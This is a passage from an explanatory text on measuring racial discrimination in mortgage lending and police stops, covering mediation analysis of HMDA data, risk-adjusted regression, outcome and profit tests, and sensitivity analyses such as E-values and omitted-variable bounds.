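| – through income | 1.4 points | not given |
| – through LTV | 0.7 points | not given |

Rajamanickam concludes that about 77% of the denial gap runs through financial features shaped by structural inequality, and that the remaining 23% is a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination.

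The direct effect is an adjusted denial gap, with all the weaknesses of one. It averages the Black–White gap among applicants with the same features, weighting each combination of features by how common it is among White applicants. The interval is also wide enough to include almost no direct effect, partly because the estimates come from a random subsample of 30,000 of the 89,465 applications.

The total disparity is given in the abstract as an observed 7.9 points, but the raw gap is 7.5. The 7.9 figure comes from the subsample after adjustment for the median income and minority share of each census tract. Rajamanickam treats these tract characteristics as coming before race, but people have a race long before they choose where to buy a home, and controlling for neighbourhood can hide redlining. Rajamanickam concedes that the tract may be partly a consequence of race, and that treating it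 as one would raise the indirect effect and lower the direct effect.

### The assumption that the proof does not drop

The paper's main theoretical claim is that its method works even if unmeasured factors, such as wage discrimination, neighbourhood disinvestment and inherited wealth, affect both the loan features and the decision. If that claim were true, it would remove the biggest obstacle to measuring direct effects in HMDA data.

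In place of the usual condition, Rajamanickam assumes three things about applicants from similar tracts:

- Race is unrelated to the decisions they would get under each combination of race and features.
- Race is unrelated to the features they would have under each race.
- Both races are present.

The first step of the proof then states, for Black applicants and some DTI d, that

E[Y(b, d)] = E[Y | Black, DTI = d]

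The left side is the denial rate if every Black applicant had a DTI of d. The right side is the denial rate among Black applicants whose DTI is actually d. The two are equal only if Black applicants with that DTI are like other Black applicants in the other respects that matter to the lender. According to the paper, its analysis no longer relies on this condition.

In the first version of the job-stability example from the discussion of colliders, the lender ignored DTI and denied Black applicants 10 percentage points more often than White applicants with equally stable jobs. Giving every Black applicant a low DTI would therefore have left their denial rate at 25%. Among Black applicants who actually had a low DTI, the rate was 10%, because they all had stable jobs.

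That example meets all three of Rajamanickam's assumptions. The gap was 0 points at a low DTI, where 75% of White applicants were, and 10 points at a high DTI, where the other 25% were. His formula therefore gives a direct effect of 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points and an indirect effect of 7.5. The true direct effect is 10 points and the true indirect effect is 0, because the lender never looked at DTI. An auditor using the formula would wrongly attribute three quarters of the gap to DTI.

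Rajamanickam credits the weaker requirement to two papers, but both need the stronger one. Díaz and Hejazi (2019), in *Causal mediation analysis for stochastic interventions*, write that they "require that all confounders of the mediator-outcome relation are measured", and draw a graph in which an unmeasured confounder invalidates the estimate. The other paper, by Nguyen and colleagues, lists the same requirement for interventional effects. Interventional effects do allow a common cause of the mediator and outcome that race itself affects, provided the analyst has measured it. A 2026 study of medical spending in Korea, *How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs Through Pain?*, uses the same kind of effect. Its data lack disease severity, so it describes the advantage of the interventional effect as one of definition, not identification.

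The claim of a lower bound has the same problem. In the second job-stability example, people with unstable jobs asked for small loans, and the gaps were 20 points at a low DTI and 10 at a high one. The formula gives 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 10 = 17.5 points, but the true figure is 10. The paper's extra assumption, that a worse DTI never helps an applicant, also holds in this example because DTI had no influence. So the 1.9 points could be too low or too high.

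The proof of the bound would fail even without unmeasured factors. It requires the DTI an applicant would have had as White to be higher, on average, than a DTI drawn at random from White applicants. Under the paper's assumptions, the two have the same distribution, so their averages are equal.

The estimator as printed also has a sign error. If lenders denied more Black applicants than the statistical model predicted, the correction should raise the direct effect, but the formula lowers it.

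### A control built from the decision

Public HMDA data omit credit scores, so Rajamanickam estimated them, using interest rates for approved loans and lenders' stated denial reasons for denied applications. The credit score control therefore depends partly on the outcome being studied, which is whether the application was denied.

Suppose Black and White applicants have identical credit histories, and a lender denies 10% of the Black applicants and 5% of the White ones, always citing credit history. If the analyst gives the lowest score to everyone denied for that reason and higher scores to everyone approved, Black and White applicants with the same score will have the same denial rate. The analysis then attributes all 5 percentage points of discrimination to credit score, as an indirect effect. The New York estimates are less extreme because approved borrowers with high interest rates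 also get low scores, but they still count some discrimination as an indirect effect.

The outcome determines how the analyst fills in the score, so the indirect effect could easily come out too large. Rajamanickam describes the error in the score as classical measurement error, which would make the indirect effect look too small, but classical error is random noise unrelated to the outcome.

Real differences in credit history probably distort the direct effect in the other direction. The estimated scores of Black and White applicants differ by only 0.18 of a quintile, which seems small beside the 41-point difference in actual scores that Bhutta and colleagues found nationally. This may be partly because conventional borrowers in New York are different. But if the estimates missed real differences in credit history, the direct effect of 1.9 points includes some of the influence of those differences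 on denials. Bhutta and colleagues found a similar effect of 2 points using actual credit scores, but given these errors, the match is weak confirmation.

The 2.4 points assigned to DTI are the least reliable of these estimates. Rajamanickam multiplied the effect of race on each feature by the effect of that feature on denial, then scaled the four products to add up to the indirect effect. Nguyen and colleagues explain that such a product equals a causal indirect effect only under strict conditions, including that the feature affects denial equally for both groups. Lenders violate this condition if they excuse a high DTI more readily for White applicants.

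The four features also overlap. Income is the denominator of the debt-to-income ratio (DTI), and a larger loan on the same house raises both DTI and LTV. If a lender turns down an applicant because her employer underpays her and her DTI is therefore higher, the denial is part of both the income path and the DTI path. Scaling the products to the right total doesn't determine how to divide that total between the paths.

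### Why an indirect effect is not disparate impact

Rajamanickam maps the direct effect onto disparate treatment and the indirect effect onto disparate impact. The match has some appeal because disparate impact concerns neutral rules, and a rule about DTI is neutral on its face. Pearl made a similar distinction when he wrote that hiring defendants must show that sex and race have no direct influence, whatever their indirect effects. But in *Griggs* the racial effect at issue came from neutral requirements, including the diploma, and the employer still lost.

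An indirect effect is only the first of three steps in a disparate impact case, followed by the questions of business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives (Lam, 2024, *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference*). Rajamanickam mentions both questions but still labels all 6.1 points as disparate impact. A lender that counts every applicant's income correctly and refuses loans that people cannot repay would also produce an indirect effect, but may not have broken any law.

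The mapping can also put conduct under the wrong doctrine. If loan officers leave out overtime pay only for Black applicants, that is disparate treatment, but the split counts the harm as indirect because it passes through DTI. If a lender requires everyone to hold six months of payments in reserve, the rule is neutral and could at most be disparate impact. Reserves aren't among the four features, so any effect of the rule that those features don't capture counts as direct.

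The same problem can lead to the wrong remedy. Rajamanickam argues that a mostly indirect gap should be addressed upstream, for example by reducing inequality in wealth or reforming underwriting guidelines. That is reasonable if the DTIs were accurate when lenders used them. If staff inflated them, the remedy is to correct the files and reopen the applications. A split at recorded DTI gives the same 2.4 points in both cases, so it can't show which remedy is needed.

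## Adjusting for repayment risk instead of loan features

An auditor who controls for debt-to-income ratio (DTI) accepts whatever weight the lender gave it. If a lender denies applicants with a high DTI 30 percentage points more often than other applicants, the regression attributes all 30 points to DTI, even if the high-DTI applicants are hardly more likely to default. Several researchers have proposed comparing applicants of equal risk instead, so that a loan feature counts only to the extent that it predicts repayment.

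### Capping what a feature may explain

Ayres proposes keeping a partly justified feature in the regression but limiting its coefficient to the largest effect that a business reason could support.

Suppose the lender above considers only DTI, and half of its Black applicants and a fifth of its White applicants have a high DTI. The raw denial gap is (0.5 − 0.2) × 30 = 9 points, and controlling for DTI reduces it to zero. If repayment records justify only 10 of the 30 points, the auditor fixes the coefficient on DTI at 10. That accounts for 0.3 × 10 = 3 points of the gap, leaving 6 for the lender to explain.

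Hutchins reported that Ayres used the example of "no doc" car loans, which lenders make without full documentation of the applicant's finances. These loans may cost a lender more, and financial experts can estimate the extra cost. But the effect associated with "no doc" loans was more than three times a reasonable estimate of that cost, and auditors using an ordinary control would have treated the whole effect as justified.

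Evidence in lawsuits has usually relied on ordinary controls. Ayres, Klein and West describe a case against Wells Fargo in *The Rise and (Potential) Fall of Disparate Impact Lending Litigation*. The bank used an algorithm to set a core price for each mortgage, then let its sales staff and brokers add a markup. The plaintiffs' expert analysed about 5.7 million loans and found that African American borrowers paid an annual percentage rate 0.67 percentage points higher than White borrowers. The gap fell to 0.26 points after he controlled for the month and the credit score, and to 0.10 after he added DTI, LTV and many other features.

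The plaintiffs used the 0.10 figure, a cautious choice. The core price already reflected the borrower's risk. If brokers also added bigger markups for borrowers with high DTIs, perhaps because those borrowers had fewer other offers, the last set of controls removed the effect of those bigger markups from the result, while a cap would have left it in.

Choosing the caps is difficult because a lender may use dozens of features, and the auditor must be able to defend the cap for each one in court.

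### Comparing applicants at equal risk

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, replace the separate caps with a single statistical estimate. They call the method risk-adjusted regression, and it has three steps:

1. Estimate each person's risk from all the available information, including features that may be proxies for race.
2. Regress the decisions on group and estimated risk alone.
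3. Calculate how far errors in the risk estimates, including those from unrecorded facts, could change the result.

For a lender, the second step is

Denied = a + b × Group + c × Risk + error

where Risk is the estimated probability of default given everything on record. The coefficient b is now the difference in denial rates between members of the two groups who are equally likely to default. DTI can affect the comparison only through the risk estimate, so nobody has to choose a cap for it.

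In the earlier redlining example, controlling for neighbourhood hid a 35-point gap. If a home's location in the refused district had no bearing on repayment and the two groups were otherwise equally risky, the risk-adjusted gap would still be 35 points. The auditor would need other lenders' records to establish this, because this lender made no loans in that district.

The auditor must also choose a measure of risk. Jung and colleagues suggest that a lending audit could use the expected profit on a loan, but the probability of default is a safer choice for a legal audit. Profit also depends on a borrower's willingness to pay more, which courts reject as a justification.

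### New York police stops

Jung and colleagues tested the method on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York City police from 2008 to 2011. Officers could pat down a stopped person's outer clothing (a frisk) if they believed the person had a weapon. They found a weapon in 1.7% of frisks.

The researchers trained a model on about 1 million stops from 2008 and 2009 to predict whether a frisk would find a weapon. The model used the time and place, the person's characteristics, the suspected crime and the reasons the officer had ticked on a standard form. They then applied it to the 1.2 million stops from 2010 and 2011 and compared frisk rates at equal predicted risk.

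| What the comparison adjusts for | Extra frisks of Black and Hispanic pedestrians, compared with White |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 to 14 points |
| All recorded features | 3 to 4 points |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | about 15 points |

The ordinary regression makes the gap look small because it adjusts for features such as "furtive movements". Officers recorded these features more often for some groups than for others, but the features were poor predictors of a weapon. The risk-adjusted gap is larger than the raw gap because stopped White pedestrians were on average more likely to be armed, yet officers frisked a smaller share of them (44%, against 57% of Black and 58% of Hispanic pedestrians).

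A single average can hide differences across risk levels. Officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than White pedestrians at every level of risk. But they frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than Black pedestrians at low risk, and less often at high risk, so which of these two groups fared worse depends on how the analyst averages across risk levels. Jung and colleagues say that disparate impact law has not settled what to do in such cases.

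The contrast may be less sharp in mortgage lending. Police officers responded only weakly to risk, frisking even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time, whereas lenders have money at stake and years of repayment data. DTI also probably predicts default better than furtive movements predict a gun. The two methods disagreed badly on the police data, but an auditor would have to run both on a lender's records to find out whether they disagree there too.

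Risk adjustment helps test whether a disparity is justified. A disparate impact case can also depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, which estimates of risk can help show. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, studied about 1.5 million stops across California in 2022. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people considerably more often than White people of comparable risk. The researchers simulated rules under which officers would search everyone above a set level of estimated risk. Under some of these rules, officers would have found more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial gaps. An auditor could similarly test whether a lender could have denied fewer Black applicants without increasing defaults.

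### Testing one feature at a time

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability Under the Civil Rights Acts*, propose a stricter test based on the Supreme Court case *Dothard v. Rawlinson*. A prison system wanted strong guards and used height as a stand-in for strength. On their reading, strength was a legitimate requirement and height did predict it, but the height rule penalized women more than the need for strength could justify.

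Their input accountability test expresses this in two regressions. An analyst first splits height into a part that strength explains and a residual:

Height = α × Strength + residual

The analyst then checks whether the residual differs by sex:

Residual = β₀ + β₁ × Female + error

If men are taller than equally strong women, β₁ is not zero, so height fails the test and the employer may not use it. For a lender, the business need is creditworthiness, so the first regression uses what the researchers call fundamentals, such as income, wealth and existing debt. A feature fails if the part of it unrelated to those fundamentals still correlates with race or sex.

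Morse's team tried this on about 307,000 loans from a consumer lender in Eastern Europe. With so many loans, even a trivial correlation can be statistically significant, so they also calculated the probability that a randomly chosen woman would have a higher value of each residual than a randomly chosen man. They ignored results within one percentage point of 50%.

Only 3 of 37 features failed. One was being in a non-civil marriage, which predicted fewer defaults and so improved an applicant's score. Women were less likely to be in one than men with the same fundamentals, so the feature penalized them. Dropping all three features barely worsened the prediction of default, with the area under the curve falling from 0.7434 to 0.7409. However, a feature could fail only if it harmed women. Being widowed also predicted fewer defaults, and its residual was further from 50% than that of non-civil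 marriage, but it passed because the difference favoured women.

The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same feature. Non-civil marriage predicted repayment, so Jung and colleagues would include it in the risk estimate, whereas Bartlett and colleagues would forbid it. The disagreement is more about law than statistics, because it depends on whether a lender may use anything that improves its predictions or only what is connected to a borrower's ability to pay.

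The input test is less useful when DTI is distorted, because it takes debts and income as given, along with other fundamentals. It can even reject useful data. Suppose loan officers inflate the DTIs of Black applicants, and the lender also records how often applicants overdraw their bank accounts, which tracks their true finances. Black applicants will overdraw less than their recorded DTIs predict, so the residual will differ by race and the overdraft record will fail the test as written, even though using it would have helped Black applicants.

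Bartlett and colleagues list measurement error in the fundamentals as a weakness. They also leave open what to do if credit scores are biased, for instance because earlier lenders wrongly refused people credit.

### Why average default rates mislead

An outcome test compares how often borrowers in each group repaid their loans, instead of estimating applicants' risk. The economist Gary Becker argued that if a bank holds minority applicants to a higher standard, only exceptionally safe ones will get loans, so minority borrowers will repay more often than White borrowers. If both groups repay equally often, the bank has presumably applied the same standard to both.

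An example adapted from Jung and colleagues shows the flaw. A lender knows each applicant's chance of repaying and approves everyone whose chance is at least 90%, whatever their race.

| Applicants | Good risks | Poor risks | Default rate among funded loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 White | 800 with a 95% chance of repaying | 200 with a 50% chance | 5% |
| 1,000 Black | 500 with a 99% chance of repaying | 500 with a 50% chance | 1% |

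White borrowers default five times as often as Black borrowers, so the outcome test wrongly indicates a double standard. In their reply to the foreclosure argument in Boston, Browne and Tootell described the opposite error, in which a lender applies a double standard but minority borrowers still default slightly more often.

Both errors occur because the average includes people who were never close to the cut-off. To find a lender's cut-off, an auditor needs to know how the borrowers who barely qualified performed, but loan records seldom identify those borrowers. Economists call this the inframarginality problem.

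Grossman and colleagues reject comparisons of error rates for the same reason. In the table, the lender refuses 100 of the 860 White applicants who would repay a loan (12%) and 250 of the 745 Black applicants who would repay (34%). The rates differ because more of the Black applicants are poor risks and the lender, which applies the same rule to everyone, cannot tell which of the poor risks would repay.

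### Comparing profits

A test based on profit can avoid the problem if the lender sets each borrower's interest rate according to risk. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans, loses the whole loan when someone defaults, and wants to earn 5%. If it expects 5% of a group to default, it must charge 10.5% interest, because 0.95 × 1.105 = 1.05. At that rate, it earns 6.1% if only 4% default and 3.9% if 6% default. The lender charges riskier groups more, but it still earns 5% on each group if it judges their risk correctly. A higher return on one group suggests that the lender charged that group too much for its risk.

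Coots and colleagues applied this idea to the 79,251 three-year personal loans from an online platform. They added up all the payments to and from each group and calculated the annualized internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate that makes the repayments worth as much as the money lent.

| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
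| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

By this measure the platform gave Black borrowers and men relatively favourable terms and overcharged women. The researchers then checked three explanations.

Lenders may want a higher return on riskier loans, so returns could differ between groups without any misjudgement. This platform did set higher return targets for riskier loans, but Black borrowers and men were among the groups with the highest average targets, and a larger share of the money lent to them was never repaid. Caution about risk would therefore have made loans to these groups slightly more profitable.

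Men and Black borrowers might also have been better at shopping around and accepted only the cheapest offers. Coots and colleagues used a separate set of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the first offer. Loans to the same groups still had the lowest returns.

They favour miscalibration as the explanation, meaning that predicted default rates differ systematically from actual ones. The platform withheld its risk scores, so they used their own model, described earlier, as a substitute. It underestimated Black borrowers' risk and overestimated women's. They also compared borrowers who paid the same interest rate, which did not require the model. Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. A lender's interest rate should rise with its estimate of risk, so these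 groups should have defaulted equally often if the estimates were calibrated.

Adding race and sex to the model fixed the errors. The researchers estimate that a lender using the corrected model would approve 1.5 percentage points more women and 3 points fewer Black applicants, and would charge Black borrowers about 0.8 points more interest. They point out that using this model would be illegal because it bases decisions on race and sex. It would also widen the racial gap in approvals. *The Arity of Disparity* describes a similar conflict in fair lending between equal outcomes and equal validity, where reducing one disparity can often worsen the other.

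These results cover personal loans on one platform, not mortgages. The platform also had to infer race from surnames and addresses, and sex from first names. This method is more likely to count people as Black if they live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, so the 7.7% partly reflects where borrowers live. The gap is still strong evidence that a race-blind model that looks accurate can misprice loans for whole groups, but it can't show whether the platform wrongly refused anyone.

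### Missing repayment data

All the risk-based methods except the input test's second step require data on who repays, which a lender has only for the loans it makes. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that a lender could refuse some minority applicants at random, offer fair terms to the rest, and pass their profit test. The lender in the earlier overtime example would also pass, because none of the Black applicants it wrongly denied appears among its funded loans.

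Missing repayment data can also make risk-adjusted regression show discrimination that did not happen. Suppose a lender denies only applicants who have both a high DTI and small cash reserves. Of these applicants, 15% would default, compared with 5% of everyone else. Half of the lender's 1,000 Black applicants and a fifth of its 1,000 White applicants have a high DTI, and half of the high-DTI applicants in each group have small reserves. The lender denies 250 Black applicants and 100 White applicants, a gap of 15 percentage points in denial rates.

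An auditor without data on reserves trains a risk model on the funded loans. Among these loans, borrowers with high and low DTIs defaulted equally often because the lender had already rejected the risky applicants. The model therefore assigns everyone a risk of 5%. Adjusting for this risk leaves the full 15-point gap, even though the lender treated equally risky applicants the same.

Jung and colleagues have the same problem, since they know only whether the people officers frisked had weapons. Their third step addresses it by bounding the gap for a given average error in the risk estimates. In lending, Blattner and Nelson's use of other debts partly addresses the problem. A lender could produce better evidence by funding a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and accepting the extra defaults as the cost of the audit.

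### Terms that cause the default

The terms of a loan can affect whether the borrower repays, whereas a frisk doesn't affect whether the person is carrying a weapon. If a lender overcharges one group and the higher payments cause more of its members to default, the group's default rate will make the higher price seem justified.

In the one-year example, suppose 5% of Black and White borrowers alike would default at a rate of 10.5%. The lender charges Black borrowers 12.9%, the rate that would suit a group with a 7% default rate. What the profit test finds depends on how they respond:

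| Black borrowers' default rate at the higher interest rate | Return on loans to Black borrowers | Return on loans to White borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.3% | 5% |
| 6% | 6.1% | 5% |
| 7% | 5% | 5% |

The test finds nothing wrong in the last row. A risk model trained on these loans would also predict higher risk for the Black borrowers, and its predictions would then justify the same high rate for the next applicants.

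Higher interest rates can themselves cause defaults, so one reply is to compare borrowers who paid the same rate. Coots and colleagues found that Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers at the same rate, and unequal rates cannot explain that difference. But they did not measure how much a higher rate raises the chance of default, so unequal rates could still have affected their other results.

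The extra 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points of mortgage interest that Bhutta and colleagues found after controls are unlikely to cause many defaults, but steering borrowers into loans that cost an extra $100 a month might. An auditor who suspects steering should estimate each applicant's risk on the same standard loan, which is possible only if some similar applicants received that loan.

### An altered DTI in the risk estimate

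The risk estimate can also include a false DTI. In the overtime example, the lender denied everyone with a recorded DTI above 45%. Each group had 100 people whose true DTI was above that limit. Ignoring overtime pushed the recorded DTIs of another 100 Black applicants above it, which caused the 10-point gap.

Suppose that 20% of people with a true DTI above 45% would default, and 5% of everyone else, and that the auditor somehow knows how all the applicants would have repaid. Of the 300 people with a recorded DTI above 45%, 200 really are above it, so the group's average default risk is 15%. A risk model that uses only recorded DTI therefore assigns 15% to each of them and 5% to everyone else. The lender denied everyone at 15% and nobody at 5%, so the risk-adjusted gap is zero, and adjusting for risk hides the discrimination as completely as controlling for DTI did.

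The result changes if the auditor includes race in the risk model:

| Inputs to the risk model | Estimated risk, White applicants above 45% | Estimated risk, Black applicants above 45% | Risk-adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded DTI | 15% | 15% | 0 points |
| Recorded DTI and race | 20% | 12.5% | 10 points |

Half of the Black applicants above the limit have sound finances, so as a group they would repay more often than the White applicants with the same recorded DTI. When the risk model includes race, the average estimated risk is 6.5% for both groups, and the regression correctly attributes the whole 10-point gap to the lender. Jung and colleagues include race in their main risk model and repeat the analysis without it. An auditor can include race to measure risk even though a lender could not lawfully use the same model to choose borrowers.

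This reply works only if the auditor has repayment data for the people whose files the lender got wrong, and there is none if the lender denied them all. If the lender instead approved them at a high interest rate, the data will show them repaying more often than their recorded DTIs predict, and the profit test could detect this as well.

Including race does not help if the lender actually raised an applicant's DTI, for example by selling her a needlessly expensive loan. Her recorded DTI is then correct and her risk of default may have risen, so under every test in this family the lender's own conduct would count as a reason to treat her worse.

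## How sensitivity analysis tests an audit's conclusion

Every adjusted denial gap depends on assumptions that auditors cannot confirm from the loan records. A sensitivity analysis calculates how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the audit's conclusion. An audit that controls for debt-to-income ratio (DTI) can be doubted for three separate reasons, and each needs its own calculation.

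| What may be wrong | Example | What the auditor must estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A risk factor is missing | Black applicants have smaller cash reserves than White applicants with the same recorded features | The factor's effect on denial, and how much more common it is in one group |
| A hidden factor affects both DTI and the decision | Job stability | How much of DTI's apparent effect on denial comes from that factor |
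| The lender changed DTI | Underwriters ignored Black applicants' overtime | How much of the DTI gap the lender created |

### A missing risk factor

The formula for omitted-variable bias gives the simplest calculation:

error in the gap = effect of the missing factor on denial × difference between the groups in that factor

Only the difference among applicants with the same controls matters. Bhutta and colleagues found a 2-percentage-point Black–White gap in national data. If small reserves raised the chance of denial by 20 points, they would explain the whole gap by being 10 points more common among Black applicants than among White applicants with the same controls. If they raised it by only 5 points, they would have to be 40 points more common, which is hard to believe.

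Cinelli and Hazlett rewrote this formula in 2020 in terms of explained variation, which lets an auditor compare factors that come in different units. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes their approach. The size of the error is

√(R²(denial) × R²(group) / (1 − R²(group))) × SD(denial) / SD(group)

Here R²(group) is the share of the remaining variation in group membership that the missing factor explains after adjusting for the controls. R²(denial) is the share of the remaining variation in denials that it explains after adjusting for the controls and group membership. The two standard deviations (SD) measure how much group membership and denials still vary after those same adjustments.

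The robustness value is the level that both shares must reach for the error to equal the whole gap. Setting them equal and solving gives

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = gap × SD(group) / SD(denial)

In the first table of 2,000 invented applicants, the gap was 2 points after controlling for DTI band. This makes f about 0.03 and the robustness value 2.9%. Cinelli and Hazlett also recommend reporting an extreme scenario, in which the missing factor explains all the remaining variation in denials. The factor would then need to explain only 0.09% of the remaining variation in group membership to eliminate the gap.

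In a step called benchmarking, auditors judge whether 2.9% is a lot by comparing the missing factor with one in their data. In the invented data, DTI band explains about 10% of the variation in group membership and 7% of the variation in denials. A missing factor that explained a third as much of each would reduce the gap to zero, so the finding is fragile. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators result in more informative bounds* (2022) describes how to get such benchmarks for a related method by leaving out each observed variable in turn and repeating the analysis. Researchers can also leave out related variables together, which would suit DTI and LTV because a larger loan raises both.

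A bigger sample does not raise the robustness value. If the invented data had 2 million applicants in the same proportions, the t-statistic for the gap would rise from 1.3 to 42, but the robustness value would still be 2.9%.

DTI is also a poor benchmark if the lender distorted it. Inflating Black applicants' DTIs strengthens the link between DTI and race, which makes it seem plausible that a missing factor is linked to race just as strongly. The lender could then use the effect of its own misconduct to argue that a nondiscriminatory factor explains the rest of the gap.

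### The E-value in the New York study

Rajamanickam tested the direct effect in the 2022 New York data with the E-value, a measure that VanderWeele and Ding proposed in 2017. It uses ratios of risks instead of shares of variation. Suppose a missing factor is g times as common among Black applicants as among White applicants, and multiplies the chance of denial by d. The most it can raise the ratio of Black to White denial rates is

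g × d / (g + d − 1)

The E-value is the number that g and d must both reach to produce the observed risk ratio, RR. Solving for it gives

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Lenders denied 9.5% of the White applicants, and the estimated direct effect was 1.9 percentage points. This gives a risk ratio of (9.5 + 1.9) / 9.5 = 1.2 and an E-value of 1.2 + √(1.2 × 0.2) = 1.69. Rajamanickam reports 1.68, from unrounded figures. He considers an estimate robust if its E-value is well above 2, and he concedes that 1.68 is more modest than he would like.

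The result is even weaker after allowing for chance. The lower end of the 95% interval for the direct effect is 0.1 points, which corresponds to a risk ratio of 9.6 / 9.5 = 1.01 and an E-value of only 1.1.

The two associations also don't have to be equal. A factor that triples the chance of denial could explain the full 1.9 points if it were a third more common among Black applicants, and 0.1 points if it were less than 2% more common. Missed payments could easily triple the chance of denial, and the study had only rough estimates of credit scores to account for them, so an E-value of 1.7 is little reassurance here.

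### Errors in estimated risk

An auditor who uses risk-adjusted regression needs to know how much errors in the risk estimates could change the result. In their 2019 version, Jung and colleagues imagined a hidden yes-or-no trait. The analyst had to assume how common the trait was, how strongly it affected the decision and how strongly it affected the outcome, and each assumption could vary with a person's other characteristics.

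Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, replace these assumptions with a single number, ε, which is the largest average difference between true and estimated risk that the analyst is willing to allow:

average of |true risk − estimated risk| ≤ ε

An algorithm then searches for the true risks that would make the adjusted gap as large or as small as possible. Every risk must lie between 0 and 1, and in the police data, the average risk of the people officers frisked in each group must match the average that the records imply.

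In an earlier example, a lender denied only applicants with both a high DTI and small reserves. A risk model trained on its funded loans predicted a 5% chance of default for everyone, but 350 of the 2,000 applicants had a true risk of 15%. The average error was therefore 350 × 10 / 2,000 = 1.75 percentage points. An auditor who allowed for an average error that large would get a range for the gap that included the correct value, zero, even though the estimate was 15 points.

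For the New York police stops, Jung and colleagues used an ε of 0.7 percentage points, which corresponded to severe hidden influences in a simulation. This is large compared with the 1.7% of frisks that found a weapon. They then split the city's precincts into three groups by the race of the people stopped. The estimated disparities were similar in all three groups, but less robust than the citywide result. In precincts where more than 97% of the people stopped were not White, an average error of 0.7 points could have reversed the direction of the disparity or hidden one about ten times as large.

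Jung and colleagues did not use Cinelli and Hazlett's method because it calculates what would happen if the analyst added true risk to a regression that already contained estimated risk. They wanted to know what would happen if true risk replaced the estimate. The two are equivalent only if estimated risk is unrelated to decisions among people with the same true risk in the same group. This is unlikely if police officers give too much weight to "furtive movements", because the estimate also depends on such features. Likewise, if a lender overreacts to DTI, estimated risk will still help to predict its denials among applicants with the same true risk.

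### A hidden cause of both DTI and denial

In the first job-stability example, equal numbers of Black and White applicants had stable jobs, but that balance disappeared among applicants with the same DTI. This is why Rajamanickam's formula for the direct effect gave 2.5 points instead of 10. An auditor who looked only at the overall balance would wrongly conclude that job stability could not distort the comparison. The E-value as Rajamanickam defines it has the same limitation, because it is based on how the missing factor is related to race before DTI is held fixed.

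The omitted-variable formula still works if the auditor uses the difference between groups at equal DTI. That difference is hard to guess, however, because controlling for DTI is what creates it. It is easier to consider how much of DTI's apparent effect on denial is real. One common approach in mediation analysis allows the errors in the equations for DTI and denial to be correlated. In the linear case, if the hidden factor is unrelated to race, this gives

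direct effect = b + p × s

indirect effect = p × (c − s)

As before, p is the difference between the groups in DTI, and b and c are the coefficients on group and DTI in the audit regression. The new term, s, is the part of c that comes from the hidden factor. The two effects always add up to b + p × c, so the hidden factor changes how the gap is split between them but not the total gap.

In the job-stability example, a high DTI is 25 percentage points more common among Black applicants. An ordinary regression gives a group coefficient of 3.6 points and a DTI coefficient of 25.7 points.

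| Part of the DTI coefficient that comes from job stability | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 points | 6.4 points |
| Half | 6.8 points | 3.2 points |
| All | 10 points | 0 points |

The last row is correct, because this lender ignored DTI. If software makes the decisions, the auditor may not have to guess how much DTI matters. She can change the DTI on a set of files, run the software again and count the decisions that change. If human underwriters make the decisions, their written policies give her some idea, but they don't show how often underwriters make exceptions.

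In the second version of the example, where people with unstable jobs asked for small loans, the DTI coefficient is −25.7 points and the group coefficient is 16.4. If all of the DTI coefficient comes from job stability, the direct effect is again 16.4 − 0.25 × 25.7 = 10 points. Even without this calculation, an auditor has reason to doubt the regression, because a high DTI appears to lower the chance of denial.

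### Hidden factors in causal fairness

In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) developed similar methods for predictors built to satisfy counterfactual fairness, a causal definition that counts the whole effect of race as unfair.

In their main example, a predictor estimates law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and admission test scores. Race may affect both, so the predictor uses only what is left of each after subtracting the part that the model attributes to race. For test scores, the model also subtracts the part it attributes to earlier grades. This works if the leftover parts are unrelated to each other. If a hidden factor affects both earlier grades and test scores, the model subtracts the wrong amounts, and some influence of race remains. A lender that tried to remove the influence of race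 from DTI and credit score could make the same mistake if a layoff had worsened both and the lender had no record of it.

The sensitivity analysis has four steps:

1. Build the predictor as if there were no hidden factor.
2. Assume a correlation between the leftover parts, and fit a second model that includes it.
3. Use the second model to calculate what each student's grades and test scores would have been if the student had been of a different race.
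4. Compare the predictions for the real and imagined versions of each student, and average the squared differences.

The analyst repeats this for stronger correlations and decides at what point the unfairness becomes unacceptable. With more than two features, the worst case may not occur when every correlation is as strong as possible, so Kilbertus and colleagues search for it with an optimization algorithm.

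In the law school data, unfairness jumped at weak correlations, rose gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then increased more sharply again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that small errors in the model caused the first jump and numerical problems caused the last increase, so the exact pattern means little. At every correlation they tried, their fair predictor was less unfair than ordinary predictors that used all the features, with or without race. The same was true in a survey of British health workers. The comparison is loose, however, because they measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness differently, by how far those predictions were from the fair predictor's.

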